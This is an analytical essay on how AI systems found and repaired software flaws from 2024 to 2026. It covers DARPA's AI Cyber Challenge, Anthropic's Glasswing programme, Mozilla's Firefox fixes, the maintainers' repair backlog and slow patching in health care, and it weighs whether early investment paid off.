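In the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2024, AI systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found one real flaw, in the database program SQLite. A year later, seven finalists analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 86%, and the share repaired from 25% to 68%.

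Better AI was only part of the reason. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the semifinal rules disadvantaged teams whose systems were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The organisers corrected this for the final and also gave teams more freedom and support.

The finalists did less well on real flaws. DARPA counted 18 found and 11 repaired, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 found and 12 repaired. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 repairs in its count were to Java programs. The systems found six real flaws in C, the language of the charity's image reader, but repaired none of them.

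DARPA's best-known cost figure is about $152 per task. But a task could be proving that a flaw existed, repairing it, judging somebody else's report, or linking such results together, so $152 isn't the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 repairs DARPA counted (43 of planted flaws and 11 of real ones). A single team would probably pay less per repair, because the seven teams often repaired the same flaws. But the $6,600 figure leaves out up to two years of engineering and DARPA's $29.5 million in prizes.

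Much of that engineering went into keeping the systems running. Wireshark, one of the programs in the final, took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a reliable system using fairly ordinary techniques could have finished in the top three.

### Big Sleep and Mythos Preview

Meanwhile, Google was developing Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws. The semifinal prompted the team to try it on SQLite, where in autumn 2024 it found a serious flaw before the code reached an official release. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, previously known only to attackers. A month later, Google announced the first 20 flaws the agent had found in free software, enough to make the news at the time.

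AISI estimates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software work. In late 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling about every eight months. By early 2026 it had shortened that estimate to under five months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling every five months multiplies it by 5.3. At either rate, waiting a year gives both defenders and attackers much better tools.

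Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 free software projects itself. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 91% were real flaws but only 62% were serious.

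The best before-and-after comparison comes from Firefox. In early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Two versions later, in April, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found with a later model, Mythos Preview, as Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports. In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

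The increase from 22 to 271 came partly from the better model and partly from a system Mozilla built between the two efforts to direct AI models and filter their reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Mozilla wrote in April that the flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all, but a thorough search that month left many for later models to find. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 41 of them reported by OpenAI, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. Mozilla had changed how it counts flaws, so the 167 can't be compared directly with the April totals. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox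 Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some of the 81 may be among the 41.

### Rewriting code in safer languages

Finding flaws one at a time may never end, so some funders would rather pay to rewrite old code in a language that prevents the most common flaws. DARPA started its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) in 2024 to automate this, and Intel's translator is part of it. The Great Refactor proposal followed in 2025.

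In July 2026, the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, reported that they had used AI to port it to Rust, a job of 535,496 lines that took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is about 49,000 lines a day, or nearly 1.5 million a month, compared with the Microsoft job advertisement's goal of one million. At Bun's rate, ten engineers could translate the Great Refactor's 100 million lines in about seven months.

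This is the developers' own account, and Bun belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI for programming. Bun was also a favourable case because its developers knew the code well and could decide for themselves when the new version was good enough to release. The charity would have to persuade scanner makers and hospitals, and there is no example of AI doing that in 11 days. But if the report is even roughly right, it is the strongest evidence in the record for putting off a type of work, because anyone who had begun translating such code by hand in 2023 would have done little that AI couldn't repeat within days in 2026.

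It also weakens an objection that Mozilla raised in April. Mozilla said it couldn't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code, especially since Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw. But those kinds are very common. Of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, 97 came from using memory the program had already released, which Rust's compiler normally prevents, so a rewrite might have avoided more than half. Firefox is far larger and more complicated than Bun, so the cost of rewriting it is still uncertain.

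### How much cheaper the work became

Better AI has made software flaws easier to find. Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. Stronger AI later made this way of finding flaws useful, so Mozilla would have lost little protection by skipping those first attempts and waiting.

It is harder to say how far the price of finding a flaw has fallen. Nobody seems to have published the obvious comparison, the cost of running Mythos Preview on the contest's planted flaws. The contest finalists say their own tools are much cheaper than the big companies' models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a search with Claude and find little of value. His company develops a rival tool, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is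 right that a large search can be expensive even if each token is cheap.

The evidence on repairs is better. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on the contest's 63 planted flaws, using a model from about the time of the final. They gave it an input that triggered each flaw. It repaired 33 of them correctly for a total of $119.53 in AI fees, or about $3.60 each. The finalists' systems repaired 43 between them, but they had to find the flaws first and manage dozens of jobs at once. So by 2025 an ordinary agent could repair about half of these flaws with hardly any special engineering.

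But experts then put a week of work into checking those repairs. They found that 20 of the 53 Claude Code repairs that had passed every automatic test were wrong. Some dealt only with the symptom, while others removed the flaw but changed what the program did. In the image library libavif, one repair stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. A charity that relied on automatic tests could send hospitals a repair like that, and a doctor might misread a scan.

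If the experts' week cost $4,000, checking the repairs cost more than 30 times as much as producing them. Cheaper AI would therefore hardly have changed the total, an example of Amdahl's law. The more accurate contest systems did better, but 16% to 21% of their repairs were still wrong. These systems used extra checks, such as testing each repair against several inputs that had triggered the flaw, or asking a model to criticise it. Later models probably make fewer mistakes, but the Firefox figures don't include an error rate to confirm this.

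### What lasted from the early work

DARPA paid the finalists to use their systems on real software after the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. They have kept finding flaws since then, so the early systems were still useful when much stronger models arrived.

They had to change a good deal first. The contest systems produced data for a scoring program, but maintainers needed reports they could read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for examining medical devices, because their software usually comes without readable source code. The company says the project has fixed many flaws in those devices, largely because healthcare providers and their suppliers cooperated closely.

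After Anthropic sent it the first flaws in February, Mozilla built its flaw-finding system around Opus 4.6 and connected it to the rest of its security work, from removing duplicate reports to shipping fixes. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla swapped the model and kept the rest. Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse the part that directs the model, but would have to build the rest to suit their own code and procedures.

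Mozilla took no more than about two months to get its system working, between the first reports in February and the release of Firefox 150 in April. As a rough estimate, it might have lost most of that time if it had waited for Mythos Preview before starting. A small project with one maintainer could easily lose more.

Some of the oldest work was among the most durable. Mozilla built its system on its existing equipment for fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The AI Cyber Challenge similarly used OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for free software. Mozilla also found that Mythos Preview repeatedly tried one way of getting past Firefox's defences and failed, because engineers had earlier redesigned that part of the browser to block the method instead of repairing individual flaws. The redesign therefore worked even against a model that didn't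 exist when it was made.

Scaffolding, the software written to get round the weaknesses of particular models, was easier to replace. One of the smallest teams in the contest final had AI write over 90% of its code and still finished fourth of seven. If a small team could do that in 2025, there was little point in spending years on elaborate scaffolding. The charity should probably put its effort into a process for handling reports and a design that limits what an attacker can reach through the image reader.

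### The repair backlog

By May, Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck in software security had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. Of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to free software projects, maintainers had repaired 75. That count was early, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days to repair a flaw before it becomes public. But some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design repairs.

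The table shows what happened next. The later figures come from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been tracking.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws the model had reported | Passed on to maintainers | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 530 (serious only) | 75 (serious only) |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| 9 November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 |

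The September figures are from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Over the next two months, the total grew by nearly 12,000, but Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By then, fewer than 5% of the flaws that maintainers knew about were recorded as fixed, down from about 9% in September.

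At 15 fixes every two months, maintainers would need more than 50 years to deal with the reports they already have. That is hard to believe, and the ledger almost certainly misses some repairs, since Anthropic warned in May that projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some reports also don't need a repair. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports in the ledger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

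Anthropic says that 94% of the reports it has checked are correct, which is very different from curl's experience. One reason may be that a newer Anthropic scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but it worked from Anthropic's own records. The number of unfixed dangerous flaws is therefore well below 38,000, though it could still be in the thousands.

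Organisations that own their code have repaired flaws much faster. Anthropic reported that its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort on Firefox. A volunteer project may have nobody else to help. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* reports that 11 of the 23 critical free software projects on a recent list had only one or two maintainers. One of them is libjpeg-turbo, which handles JPEG images on Android and in most browsers, and one person does most of the work. The charity's image reader is in a similar position.

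AI can write a fix, but a maintainer still has to accept it. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, said this is the tricky step because free software has always depended on trust between people (Higgins, *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*). Even an accepted fix may not reach users. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for security fixes that a project has made in its current code but left out of its released versions (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Nisimi calls these omissions backport gaps, and AI has made them much easier to find.

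Patches take longest to install in health care, the charity's own field. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an American health official told the press that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. The contest systems took an average of 45 minutes to write a repair, less than a hundredth of 1% of that time, so writing it instantly would make no noticeable difference to a hospital.

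Finding flaws still matters. In October 2026, OpenAI and outside researchers discovered a severe flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* reports that the flaw had been there since 2014. After the discovery, safety depended on how quickly users responded, and American security agencies urged them to install the fix or take their systems offline. Anthropic has decided to shift its support for defenders gradually from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes into use. The charity would similarly do better to pay for a maintainer's time than for another search, at least until it has dealt with the reports it already has.

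### How long the head start lasted

Defenders got a head start of four to five months. Anthropic announced early access on 7 April, and GLM-5.3, the open model that Anthropic thinks ended the advantage, came out in August. That gap is at the lower end of the usual lag for open models in hacking ability. Some defenders had longer because they received access or reports before the announcement.

Mozilla used the head start well. Browsers update quickly, and it released most of its Mythos Preview repairs on 21 April, more than three months before GLM-5.3. An organisation that takes 60 to 90 days to install a repair could also have finished in time if the software's maker had been as fast as Mozilla. But many makers were slower, and Anthropic had recorded only 202 fixes by September. Much of the head start passed before the slower makers read the reports sent to them.

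Hospitals had almost no chance of patching the flaws in time. Health organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, so a repair issued on the day of Anthropic's announcement would reach the average one in August 2027, a year after GLM-5.3. Even a repair from the contest final in August 2025 would take until December 2026. To protect hospitals in time, somebody would have had to find and repair the flaws by April 2025, before both the contest final and Mythos Preview, when AI could have found only some of them. For users this slow, the useful early work was to shorten the 491 days, which didn't require a better model.

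The period of protection after each new repair is now much shorter than four months. In the Firefox test mentioned earlier, GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to build its attacks on six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, according to astera.ru's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox*. The test took place in a prepared laboratory setting, so a real attacker might have needed longer. Mozilla responded on 29 October with a plan to publish certain repairs at different times, so that fewer are visible before users have installed them, according to Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Mozilla was already keeping some of its tests private until the update was ready.

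Attackers don't seem to have used many of the flaws that Anthropic found. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly listed vulnerabilities to the company and knew of attacks using only two of them. This could mean that the head start worked, that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that nobody has noticed other attacks yet.

### What might have happened anyway

Nobody can know what would have happened from 2023 to 2026 without the AI Cyber Challenge. AI companies were already improving their coding models because programmers would pay for them, and a contest with 42 teams probably had little effect on that. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits and may have learned something from the teams. The clearest sign of influence is that the semifinal led Google's Big Sleep team to examine SQLite, but without the contest the team might have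 found flaws in other software.

The contest's effect on particular programs is easier to estimate. The finalists found their 83 real flaws between August 2025 and March 2026, one to eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview would have found all of them in April, the early work gained that much time. Maintainers also received the reports before the flood of 2026, so they probably had more time to deal with them. The gain of a few months from a two-year programme is similar to the whole head start that Glasswing gave defenders.

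Most of the other numbers come from people with a stake in them. Anthropic sells the model and keeps the records, Mozilla was describing its own success, and Bun's developers reported their own speed. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues looks independent, but it comes partly from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They did report several of that team's failures, including one that made it lose every challenge in one of the Java projects. The slow rate of repair is perhaps the most reliable finding, because Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate it.

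Software also gives AI unusually quick feedback. When a program crashes, an agent learns within seconds that it has found a flaw, and it can run the program again to see whether a repair works. The contest showed that repair is harder when this signal is weak. Neither the finalists' systems nor the agents in the later laboratory tests could repair seven of the planted flaws. Four of these made the program run forever instead of crashing, which left little trace of where the fault was. DNA screening gives no comparable signal when it misses a dangerous sequence, and diplomats may not learn that their definition of an incident is faulty until they need it.
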